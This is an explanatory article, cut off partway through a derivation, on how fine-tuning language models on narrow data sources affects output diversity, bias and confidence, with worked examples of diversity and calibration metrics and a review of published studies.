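# Output diversity and bias in language models fine-tuned on narrow data sources

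## Narrow data, frequent answers and three separate faults

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous general collection of text, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Those examples may come from a handful of hired writers, the members of one online community, or another language model. A model fine-tuned on such a source can give the source's most common answer far more often than the source did, and without expressing any doubt. Researchers call the loss of variety mode collapse, after the mode, the most frequent value in a set. However, some models give more varied answers after fine-tuning than before.

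### From probabilities to answers

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the software picks one word, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer phrase, until the model produces an end marker. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

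Variety depends heavily on how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. If it always takes the most probable word, a method called greedy decoding, the same prompt yields "all" every time, even though that word's probability is only about 0.44. If it samples, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred. The software can also adjust the probabilities by dividing the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while 10 brings all four words close to 0.25 each. A model with fairly spread-out probabilities can therefore still produce near-identical answers, so anyone studying them has to rule out how the words were picked before attributing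 the similarity to training.

Training sets the probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in billions of tokens of web pages and books, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model already has a slant, because authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the text. It is also bad at doing what people ask. When someone told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a similar request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

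Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model to reproduce good responses to instructions. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token in the example response. This favours matching the frequencies in the data. Suppose that, of 100 example responses to a question, 70 answer A, 20 answer B and 10 answer C. A model that gives the answers in those proportions has the lowest possible average penalty, about 0.80, while one that puts 98% on A and 1% on each of the others averages about 1.40. A perfect fit therefore preserves minority answers, although real training, with limited data, can fall well short of one.

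Preference tuning comes next. People or another model compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each comparison records which response was preferred, but not how often the rejected one should still appear. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the goal is to settle on the right answer.

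### Few writers, similar writers, few teachers

The simplest kind of narrow source is a small group of writers. The *Aya Dataset* (2024) collects instructions and responses from volunteers in many languages. The median language had 15 contributors, but one volunteer supplied all the Zulu examples and another supplied all the Sindhi ones. In 12 languages, the five most active people contributed every example. A model that learns to follow Zulu instructions from this dataset learns from only one person's habits and opinions. Datasets written by paid workers have had the same problem for years. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) lists one dataset in which 99 workers wrote more than 100,000 sentences, and notes that a few people tend to write most of the material even in groups like this.

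Sometimes the narrowness is deliberate, and then it isn't a fault that a model sounds like one author. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) fine-tuned models on the complete works of individual authors. In one comparison, readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the model's imitation of Junot Díaz to one by a human writer with similar training.

A source can also have many writers who are all of one kind. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on Twitter posts by American partisans. The models' sentences about the other side were then almost seven times as likely to be negative as those about their own side. Adding more partisans of the same party would hardly have reduced this bias. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) describes similar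 work with GPT-Neo, a small open model, using posts from online communities. Models trained for more than two passes over the posts had a problem besides slant. They tended to ignore the prompt and write only about the community's niche themes. The posts were the same, so the extra concentration on those themes came from the longer training.

The third possibility is to have a few stronger models, known as teachers, write the examples, which is cheaper than hiring people. Olmo 3 Think, an open model, learned from about 2.3 million worked answers, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces all of them to two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The number of examples is a poor measure of breadth in a case like this. Unlike human writers, each teacher has also been through its own fine-tuning and may already favour one answer heavily,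 so the new model can inherit a preference that its own training did nothing to create.

The same distinctions apply to ratings. A preference dataset may reflect the judgments of a few raters, many similar raters, or a single model.

### One forum, three faults

Suppose 70% of an online forum's members answer a question with A, 20% with B and 10% with C. Among the wider public, the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%. A developer fine-tunes a model on the forum's posts but wants the model to reflect the public. The forum's members are the source population, and the public is the target population. A is the modal (most frequent) answer in both.

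| | A | B | C | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider public | 40% | 35% | 25% | |
| Forum | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Model that copies the forum | 70% | 20% | 10% | Source bias |
| Model that always answers A | 100% | 0% | 0% | Source bias and sharpening |
| Model that always answers A and calls it certain | 100% | 0% | 0% | Source bias, sharpening and misplaced confidence |

The model that copies the forum has learned its data perfectly, so its 30 extra points on A are source bias, the difference between the people who supplied the data and the people the model is supposed to reflect. More posts from the same forum would not change this gap, but answers from other people could close it.

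The model that always answers A also exceeds the forum's 70% rate for that answer by 30 points. This excess is sharpening, which the forum's members did not cause. It can come from training or from sampling alone. A model that had learned the forum's 70/20/10 split exactly would, at a temperature of 0.5, answer A about 91% of the time, B 7% and C 2%. With greedy decoding, it would always answer A.

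Confidence is also a separate matter. A model could answer A every time while adding that many people disagree, or it could vary its answers and state each one as certain. If the question has a right answer, the model is overconfident when it is wrong more often than its wording implies. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the question is a matter of opinion, presenting A as certain hides that 60% of the public would have answered something else.

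Fixing one fault need not fix the others. Replacing the forum with a representative sample of the public would remove source bias, but a model that still answered A every time would leave out that same 60%. In practice, the faults do occur together. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, cite work by Bisbee and colleagues on simulated respondents to an American election survey. The simulations reproduced average answers well but were systematically biased, overconfident and much too uniform.

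### When sameness is the right result

Whether a lack of variety matters depends on the question. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types according to what would count as a meaningful difference between two responses. A model should give the same answer every time it is asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country, but if asked to name any Spanish-speaking country, it has many correct answers and should not always give the same one. The number of divisors of 196 is fixed, but there are several ways to work it out, and a student might want to see more than one. For riddles or advice about a Mother's Day present, variety is much of what the user wants. For questions about history, different perspectives on the facts are welcome, but a model pushed too hard towards variety could misreport the events.

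The same tendency can help in one task and do harm in another. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared model output with human writing that the models had probably seen in training. In programming, the models gave correct and efficient solutions more often than the human sample did. They also used a narrower range of algorithms, and Wu and colleagues worry that many companies could end up with the same vulnerability in their code. The results were worse for book reviews. Across 742 books, the average sentiment of human reviews covered nearly the whole range from zero to one. Reviews from Llama-2-chat, an open model from Meta, mostly averaged above 0.85, even for books that had divided readers.

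When a model's responses become less varied, some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured this on tasks with checkable answers by comparing variety among all responses with variety among correct ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the fall in variety remained among correct responses. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety there came from mistakes. A raw fall in diversity can therefore overstate the harm, by an amount that varies a lot between tasks.

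### Does fine-tuning cause the convergence?

Researchers disagree about where the convergence comes from. Narrow fine-tuning may cause it or may expose a preference the base model already had. In some cases, fine-tuning reduces the convergence.

Some of the evidence that fine-tuning reduces the variety of a model's output comes from Olmo 3. Its developers trained two versions, Think and Instruct, with the same sequence of methods, but Instruct's SFT examples came from a wider set of sources. Karouzos and colleagues found that after SFT, Think had lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning and Instruct had lost 38%. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the Think model as it stood after SFT. The two versions were also similar by the end of all the training stages, when Think retained 38% of the original variety and Instruct 34%.

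Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue for exposure. They asked a Llama 3.1 base model for metaphors about time, opening the prompt with a cheerful phrase typical of a chat assistant. Without any fine-tuning, the model compared time to a river in 87% of its responses. They then fine-tuned it on a set that included one example likening time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt that metaphor, and the river remained the most common at 48%. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their further test limits that conclusion, since five to seven copies of the implausible metaphor were enough to teach it. A narrow source may repeat its most frequent answer thousands of times, so the test with repeated copies resembles the forum more closely than the test with a single example.

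The evidence that fine-tuning can reduce convergence comes mostly from surveys. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested four instruction-tuned models. In three of them, two answers to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 real survey answers, all four were typically within 10% of the human rate, although very small training sets at first made one model more uniform. Wang and colleagues increased variety with a narrower source, using data from far fewer people. When they simulated 929 participants in a security experiment with GPT-4.1, they got only 19 distinct combinations of beliefs, compared with 340 among the real participants. After fine-tuning on about 30 of those people, one version produced 374.

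Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found the opposite with answers from the World Values Survey, one of the surveys that Skobelev and colleagues used. Fine-tuning made the most accurate model better at predicting individual answers but cut the spread of its answers from 64% of the human level to 50%. Ziaei trained that model on preference pairs, whereas Skobelev and colleagues used plain SFT. This difference in training may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because the answers of a smaller model that Ziaei trained with SFT also narrowed slightly.

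Differences in how varied the base model's answers are may explain why some of these results conflict. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes that later training suppresses variety whenever its data cover a narrower range of meanings than the base model does. A base model that splits its answers to the forum's question 40/35/25 would lose variety by learning the forum's shares perfectly, even without sharpening. A base model that already answered A 95% of the time would gain variety from the same posts. Detecting sharpening therefore requires comparing the fine-tuned model's answers with the source's own shares, not just with the base model's answers, and those shares are unavailable in many studies of finished models.

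## How diversity, bias and confidence are measured

A researcher who knows how often the source gives each answer must still measure how far the model's answer frequencies differ from the source's. This takes simple arithmetic for multiple-choice questions, but free text is harder because two replies can make the same point with almost no words in common.

### Counting matches

The collision probability is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the same population match. It equals the sum of the squared answer shares. For the forum described above, with its 70/20/10 split, it is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Dividing 1 by the collision probability gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally popular answers that would give the same collision probability. The forum has three different answers but an effective number of about 1.85. The wider public, split 40/35/25,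 has a collision probability of 0.345 and an effective number of about 2.90.

The collision ratio, R, is the model's collision probability divided by that of a reference population. A model that always answers A has a collision probability of 1, so its R against the forum is 1/0.54, or about 1.85. R is above 1 when the model's answers match one another more often than the reference population's do, and below 1 when they match less often. R alone is not enough to identify the cause of a difference. For example, a model that had learned the forum's shares perfectly would still have an R of about 1.54 if the software sampled from it at a temperature of 0.5.

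The result also depends heavily on the reference. The model that always answers A has an R of 2.90 against the public. This is the product of the forum's own R against the public (1.57), which reflects source bias, and the model's R against the forum (1.85), which reflects sharpening. A researcher who compared the model only with the public would wrongly attribute the forum's existing narrowness to training. Conversely, a model that reproduced the public's shares exactly would have an R of 0.64 against the forum and would look too varied.

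R is awkward to compare across questions because its maximum depends on how much the forum agrees. A collision probability cannot exceed 1, so no model can have an R above 1.85 against the forum. If 95% of the forum agreed on an answer, the maximum would be only 1.1, and a model that never gave the minority answer would appear to match the forum almost perfectly.

Summing the squared shares of each answer overstates agreement in small groups because it includes pairing each person with themselves. If ten forum members split 7/2/1, the sum is 0.54, but only 49% of pairs of different people match. Skobelev and colleagues count only pairs of different people when they estimate the human figure. For the model, they read the probability of each listed option directly, so they do not have to estimate it from samples.

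Pooled shares also don't show whether answers vary between people or within each person. On one forum, 70% of members might always answer A, 20% always B and 10% always C. On another, every member might waver, giving each answer with those same probabilities. Both forums have a collision probability of 0.54, but only the first has members who consistently disagree. Asking everyone twice would distinguish the forums, because members of the first would always repeat their answer, while members of the second would do so only 54% of the time. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) apply this idea in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, using human data in which each participant twice chose a colour to go with a word, such as "chalk". They use the repeated answers to compare variation within one person with variation between people, and look for the same pattern in simulated individuals.

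### The right diversity and the wrong opinions

A model could swap the forum's shares of A and C, answering A 10% of the time, B 20% and C 70%. Its collision probability would be 0.54 and its R exactly 1, even though its most common answer is the one forum members give least often. This happens because the sum of squared shares doesn't depend on which answer has which share.

Jensen-Shannon distance keeps that information. To compare the forum with the public, a researcher averages their shares, which gives 55% for A, 27.5% for B and 17.5% for C. To measure how far each group lies from this average, the researcher multiplies the group's share for each answer by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the average share, then adds up the results. This gives 0.071 for the forum and 0.067 for the public. The mean of these two values is 0.069, and the distance is its square root, 0.26.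 The distance ranges from 0 for groups with identical shares to 1 for groups with no answers in common.

| Model | R against forum | R against public | Distance from forum | Distance from public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the forum | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Copies the public | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Always answers A | 1.85 | 2.90 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Swaps the forum's A and C | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

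The distance does not show whether a model is too uniform or too varied, so it works best alongside R. It also does not account for the order of the answer options. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", moving a tenth of the answers by one point can increase the distance as much as moving them by four.

Published figures are not always comparable, because many researchers report the divergence, which is the value before the square root, and some use natural logarithms. The divergence between the forum and the public in natural logarithms is 0.048, compared with the distance of 0.26. Total variation is a simpler measure, equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It is 0.30 for the forum and the public, meaning that 30% of the forum's answers would have to change to match the public's.

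Real models can have an R near 1 even when their answers are far from people's. Before any fine-tuning on survey data, Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, had a median R of 0.99 on the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey. But in all twelve combinations of model and survey that Skobelev and colleagues tested, including this one, the median total variation before fine-tuning was at least 0.318. This means that roughly a third or more of a model's answers to a typical question would have had to change to match people's.

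### Scoring free text

Two essays almost never match word for word, so researchers can instead score the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 and average the scores over many pairs. R then becomes the model's average similarity divided by the human average. For computer programs, Skobelev and colleagues base the score on the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. Most other scores for free text describe a set of replies without a reference population, so researchers also have to calculate them for the human replies.

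The simplest of these is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies divided by the total number of such sequences. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) shows a model's endings for a story about a fire next door. At a low temperature, four of the five endings were "It was a fire." Those four sentences contain 16 words, only 4 of them different, so their distinct-1 score is 0.25. Longer replies tend to score lower because common words recur. Karouzos and colleagues therefore use an adjusted version, which divides the number of different sequences by the number expected from as many random draws from the model's vocabulary.

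To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The usual diversity score is the average cosine distance over all pairs of replies. If three replies have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average similarity is 0.4 and the score is 0.6. The Olmo 3 losses quoted earlier come from this measure.

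The average distance between replies increases little once a set is varied. If replies fall into equal groups with nothing in common, and self-pairs count, two groups score 0.5, four score 0.75 and eight score 0.875. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) instead proposes an effective number of distinct replies, which would be 2, 4 and 8 for the same sets. It is calculated from a table of the similarities between all n replies, divided by n. The eigenvalues of this table add up to 1 and act like the shares of separate groups. The Vendi score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where λ is each eigenvalue. Four replies that form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs, have eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so they score 2. Two replies with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 replies.

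If the forum's three answers had nothing in common, its Vendi score would be 2.23, while the collision method gives 1.85 effective answers. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the logarithm in the Vendi score gives rare answers more weight than the squaring in the collision method. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order, and order 2 gives the collision-based figure. Readers concerned about minority answers need to know which order a study used, since a high-order score may barely change when those answers disappear.

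The choice of score affects results. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on three properties: how many categories a set contains, how evenly the texts spread across them, and how different the categories are. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one property at a time, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure isolated a single property. Average pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives, and they advise against using it. Their best overall choice was graph entropy, which links the texts into a network before scoring them, and their second was the Vendi score.

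The results also depended on the embedding model. Average distance was weak at detecting both the number of categories and the evenness of the spread with one embedding model, but reasonable at both with another. Small differences between language models are therefore less reliable in studies that use average distance. However, these tests used large sets of encyclopedia sentences, which are quite unlike 16 replies to one prompt, so the ranking of measures may not carry over.

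Diversity can also be measured by how often responses contradict each other. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, use a classifier that labels whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each sentence that follows from another subtracts 1, and neutral pairs add nothing. This suits questions on which people take sides, but two stories can be completely different without contradicting each other. A high score can also come from incoherent responses. Karouzos and colleagues found that contradictions outnumbered sentences that followed from one another in one Olmo 3 model's replies about contested values, and could not tell whether this reflected several viewpoints or incoherence.

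### Different words, same meaning

Tevet and Berant distinguish diversity of form (how a reply is worded) from diversity of content (what it communicates). They asked crowdworkers to write five replies to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content and structure. Each worker then picked one of their replies and rephrased it five times. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set of replies included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really". Another included "Not much" and "Very little, it was uneventful", which say the same thing.

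Tevet and Berant then measured how well each score separated the varied sets from the rephrased ones, using a correlation where 1 is perfect. For replies to online comments, the correlation was 0.34 for distinct-n, 0.59 for a sentence-embedding measure and 0.63 for human raters. The contradiction score later matched the embedding measure at 0.59, and rose to 0.62 when Stasaski and Hearst weighted each judgment by the classifier's confidence. Human raters had a larger lead on the other two tasks, completing stories and continuing three-word prompts.

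When Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead, the order reversed, and distinct-n tracked the temperature better than human raters did, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.81. They conclude that temperature mostly changes form. A rise in distinct-n at a higher temperature is therefore weak evidence that the model expresses more ideas.

Fine-tuning can make a model's wording more varied while making its meaning less varied. On a story-writing task, the adjusted distinct-n score, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the Think version. Average embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Using distinct-n alone would show a large gain in diversity but not that the stories had become more similar in content.

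Whether tuning appears to raise or lower diversity can also depend on which outputs the researcher compares. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared replies to different prompts and found that instruction-tuned models had higher lexical but lower semantic diversity than their base models. Other work it describes compared several replies to the same prompt and found that preference-tuned models scored lower on both. Comparing replies to the same prompt is the better test of whether a model has settled on one answer, because replies to different prompts can vary even if the model always answers each prompt the same way.

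### Measuring confidence

A model's confidence can be a number it states or the probability it assigns to its answer. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) calls expected calibration error the most common way to compare confidence with accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

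Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions. On 60 of them it gives 95% confidence but gets 45 right, which is 75%. On the other 40 it gives 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The error would also be 0.12 if the model had been underconfident by the same amount, so it does not show that the model was overconfident.

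The measured error depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Language models tend to state a few round numbers, such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a boundary can shift many answers at once. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that changing from 10 bins to 20 in a test of GPT-5.2 altered the error by up to about 13% of its value. Small tests also exaggerate the error. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 70% confidence on ten questions will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and any other result counts as miscalibration. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the standard estimate therefore comes out positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

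A model can have a low calibration error and still give confidence scores that are not useful. If it gives 95% confidence on every answer and gets 95% of them right, its calibration error is zero, but a user cannot tell which answers to doubt. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can look deceptively good when accuracy is high. Testers should therefore include questions that the fine-tuned model often gets wrong.

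Calibration error does not apply directly to opinions, which have no correct answer. A researcher can instead ask the model what share of the public would choose a given answer. If the model's estimate is 95% and the true figure is 40%, the estimate overstates agreement with that answer by 55 points.

### Designing the evaluation

Evaluators should first decide whose range of answers the model should reflect, then collect those people's answers to the same prompts that the model receives. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) instead compared 18 models' responses to 112 writing tasks with emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages written before ChatGPT. The models had higher lexical diversity than the human collection in all 72 combinations of model and type of writing. This does not establish that people would have written less varied responses to the tasks, because the human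 texts were not written for them. The models also used em dashes at least twelve times as often as the human writers, a difference that Roongta and colleagues say may partly reflect typography and the age of the collections.

The evaluation should compare the model's answers with those of its source and those of the target population, and report the two gaps separately. The researcher therefore needs the source's own answers to the test questions.

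Test data should come from people who contributed nothing to training. Someone who answers A in one post will probably answer A in the next, often in similar words. If the developer sets aside random posts, the model can do well by remembering individual people, and the test will show little about the rest of the population. Skobelev and colleagues set aside 10% of survey respondents. For their strictest test, they also excluded everyone whose answers they had used to monitor training. Among the remaining respondents, the median R after fine-tuning on all the training data was between 1.03 and 1.08, so the models' diversity stayed close to the human level.

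The match on individual answers looked worse for the held-out people, with a median total variation of 0.19 to 0.28, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 when the human data included everyone. Some of that difference may arise because the models had learned the training respondents' answers. Much of it could be noise, because the test allowed groups with as few as five held-out people, which is too few to estimate a population's answers reliably.

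The number of samples drawn from the model also matters. An answer the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from 16 samples about 19% of the time, but from 50 samples only about 0.5% of the time. A researcher with few samples could easily conclude that the model had lost an answer it still gives.

Sampling settings can remove an answer entirely. Karouzos and colleagues took 16 samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p cut-off of 0.95, which keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest. Under these settings, a model that had learned the forum's 70/20/10 split perfectly, and gave its answer as a single token, would output A 89% of the time, B 11% and C never. Using the same settings for every model, as Karouzos and colleagues did, makes comparisons between models fairer. For comparisons with people, a temperature of 1 with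 no cut-off is a better starting point.

Diversity scores also need a check on quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes that a random set of sentences can look diverse in both form and content. Tevet and Berant found that human raters instead gave low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets, so they asked raters to judge quality first and then ignore it when rating diversity.

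When answers can be marked right or wrong, comparing the diversity of all replies with that of the correct ones, as described earlier, helps distinguish lost errors from lost solutions. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 8 of 16 attempts, using two methods equally often, and makes a different mistake in each of the other 8. A fine-tuned model that gets all 16 right has lost only errors if it still uses both methods equally often, but it has also lost a valid solution if it uses only one. The comparison needs at least two correct replies per question, so it is of little use for the hardest questions.

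Opinions and stories have no set of correct answers to compare a model's output with. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can detect that the output has narrowed but not which perspectives are missing. To find out, a researcher has to list the views that people in the target population hold and count how often the model expresses each one.

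## Why training can favour the most frequent answer

Supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model for departing from the source's frequencies, so in principle a capable enough model trained on enough examples should reproduce the forum's 70/20/10 split. In practice, many models give answer A more often than the forum does, and some give it less often. The difference can come from how the software samples answers, too few answers or writers in the training data, the model's tendencies before fine-tuning, or the order in which it learns patterns during training.

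### The lowest penalty

The average penalty over the forum's answers is the sum of two parts. The first is the forum's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its members' answers are. This is the minimum of about 0.80 given earlier, and no model can reduce it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the forum to the model, which is zero when the model's shares equal the forum's and positive otherwise. A model that gives the public's 40/35/25 split has an average penalty of 0.99, so its divergence is 0.19. A model that puts 98% on A has a divergence of 0.59. A model that puts 100% on A has an infinite penalty, because it gives B a probability of zero and B appears in the data.

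On average, training updates move the model's probability for A towards A's share of the examples. Each example of A raises the model's raw score for A in proportion to the probability the model gives to other answers, and each example of B or C lowers that score in proportion to the probability the model gives to A. If 70% of the examples are A and the model already answers A 80% of the time, each example of A raises the score by 0.2 units and each of the others lowers it by 0.8. Averaged over all examples, that is 0.14 up and 0.24 down, so the score falls. The two effects cancel out only when the model gives A 70% of the time, because examples of B and C are less common but each one then changes the score more.

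This balancing requires several answers to the same question. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the SFT target for each token puts all the probability on the token the expert wrote. If a hundred forum posts answer one prompt, their targets average out to the share of posts giving each answer. If the prompt has only one example response, a model gets the lowest penalty on it by giving that response every time. Any remaining variety has to come from other prompts, pretraining, or stopping training before the model fits the example perfectly.

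The argument also applies only to SFT. Preference tuning has a different objective, and its best solution can be less varied than the human answers, no matter how much data the developer collects.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

A model that has learned the right shares can still produce the wrong ones, as in the earlier example where a temperature of 0.5 turned 70/20/10 into about 91/7/2. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.5, this squares the forum's shares, giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and divides each by their total of 0.54. Answer A goes from 3.5 times as common as B to about 12 times as common.

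| Sampling method | A | B | C | R against forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 1.54 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.85 |

A higher temperature can sometimes reverse sharpening caused by training. If a model has learned 91/7/2, sampling at a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each share and restores 70/20/10. Skobelev and colleagues prove that this works only when the source's shares are some power of the model's. Temperature cannot change how the answers rank from most to least common. In their example, the source gives six answers with shares of 30%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 25% and 30%, while the model gives them 50%, 25%, 12%, 7%, 4% and 2%. The source has an effective number of 4 answers and the model about 3. Some temperature above 1 would raise the model's effective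 number to 4, but the last answer, which ties for most common in the source, would still be the model's least common.

With longer answers, the software applies the temperature to each token, so a low temperature favours the most common wording, even when it expresses a minority view. If 40% of a group write "Yes" and 60% disagree in six equally common ways that each begin with a different word, a model that has learned this perfectly disagrees 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each share and rescales the results to total 100%. The square of 40% is 0.16, and the squares of the six 10% shares add up to 0.06, so the model says "Yes" about 73% of the time. Greedy decoding always produces "Yes".

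### Too few answers

The effect of a small sample is easiest to see in a simple learner that stores the n answers it was shown and replies by picking one at random. Two replies use the same stored answer with probability 1/n, in which case they must match. Otherwise they use different stored answers, which match as often as two forum members' answers do. If C is the forum's collision probability, the learner's expected collision probability is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)C, or C + (1 − C)/n.

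After the learner has stored ten answers to the forum's question, its expected collision probability is 0.586, compared with the forum's own 0.54, so their ratio, R, is only about 1.09. For a question with 1,000 equally likely answers, the source's collision probability is 0.001, but a learner that has stored 100 answers has an expected collision probability of about 0.011, which gives an R of about 11. In general, the expected R after n stored answers is 1 + (N − 1)/n, where N is the source's effective number of answers. To keep R below 1.1, the learner needs about nine answers to the forum's question and almost 10,000 to the question with 1,000 possible answers.

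Which answer this kind of repetition favours depends on the sample. Skobelev and colleagues give the example of three equally common answers and a sample of six. One answer might appear four times and the other two once each, which raises the collision probability from 0.33 to 0.50. The answer that appears four times will differ from sample to sample, so every answer has its correct share when averaged over many samples. But a developer usually has just one sample, and the learner repeats whatever happened to be common in it. For an open-ended question, that may not be the source's most frequent answer.

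The n in the formula is the number of answers to one question. In a dataset with a million prompts and one response to each, n is 1 for every prompt, and the simple learner would give the same answer each time it saw the same prompt. A neural network can do better, because it also learns from similar prompts, but it can also do worse. Skobelev and colleagues warn that no adjusted value of n makes the formula hold for networks in general. The underlying problem still seems relevant to networks. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes lost variety partly to models neglecting infrequent patterns in the fine-tuning data and partly to their forgetting what they knew before.

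Small errors can also multiply over a long text. Suppose the simple learner chose among 100 equally likely continuations at every step and had seen 1,000 examples at each step. Two of its samples would match about 1.1 times as often as they should at any one step, but over 50 steps, whole texts would match about 112 times as often as they should. This calculation assumes that the errors at each step are independent and that every branch is equally varied, so it doesn't predict what a real model would do.

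### Too few writers

Many posts do not help much if they come from few people. Suppose 2% of the forum's members hold a certain view, and each member always expresses the same view. The chance that 100 randomly chosen writers all lack it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the developer instead gets the 100 posts by taking five from each of 20 writers, the chance that the view is missing rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 149 writers.

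If any of the 20 writers holds the view, it makes up at least 5% of the posts. Its average share across samples that include it is about 6%, three times the true figure. A small group of writers therefore tends to either omit a rare view or overrepresent it.

When writers contribute unequally, the 1/n in the collision formula must also be replaced with the chance that two posts picked at random come from the same writer. With 20 writers who contribute equally, this chance is 0.05, and the expected collision probability for the forum's question is 0.563. If one of them writes half the posts and the other 19 share the rest equally, the chance rises to 0.26, equivalent to having fewer than four equal contributors, and the expected collision probability rises to 0.66. Datasets in which a few people write most of the material, like those described earlier, are therefore narrower than their number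 of contributors suggests.

If the rare view is missing from the training data, the developer's choice of writers excluded it, so its absence is source bias rather than sharpening. More posts from the same writers would help only if they sometimes changed their minds.

### When fine-tuning leaves a model too varied

A network can also miss the source's shares in a consistent direction, and this can make it too varied. Skobelev and colleagues imagine training many models, each on a new sample from the same source. They show that the expected value of R for a question is

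1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C

where C is again the source's collision probability. The variance measures how much the probability of each answer differs from one trained model to another, added up over the answers. Bias here has its statistical meaning: an answer's average probability across the models minus its true share. The formula squares these differences and adds them up. To get the alignment, it multiplies each difference by the answer's true share, adds up the results and doubles the total.

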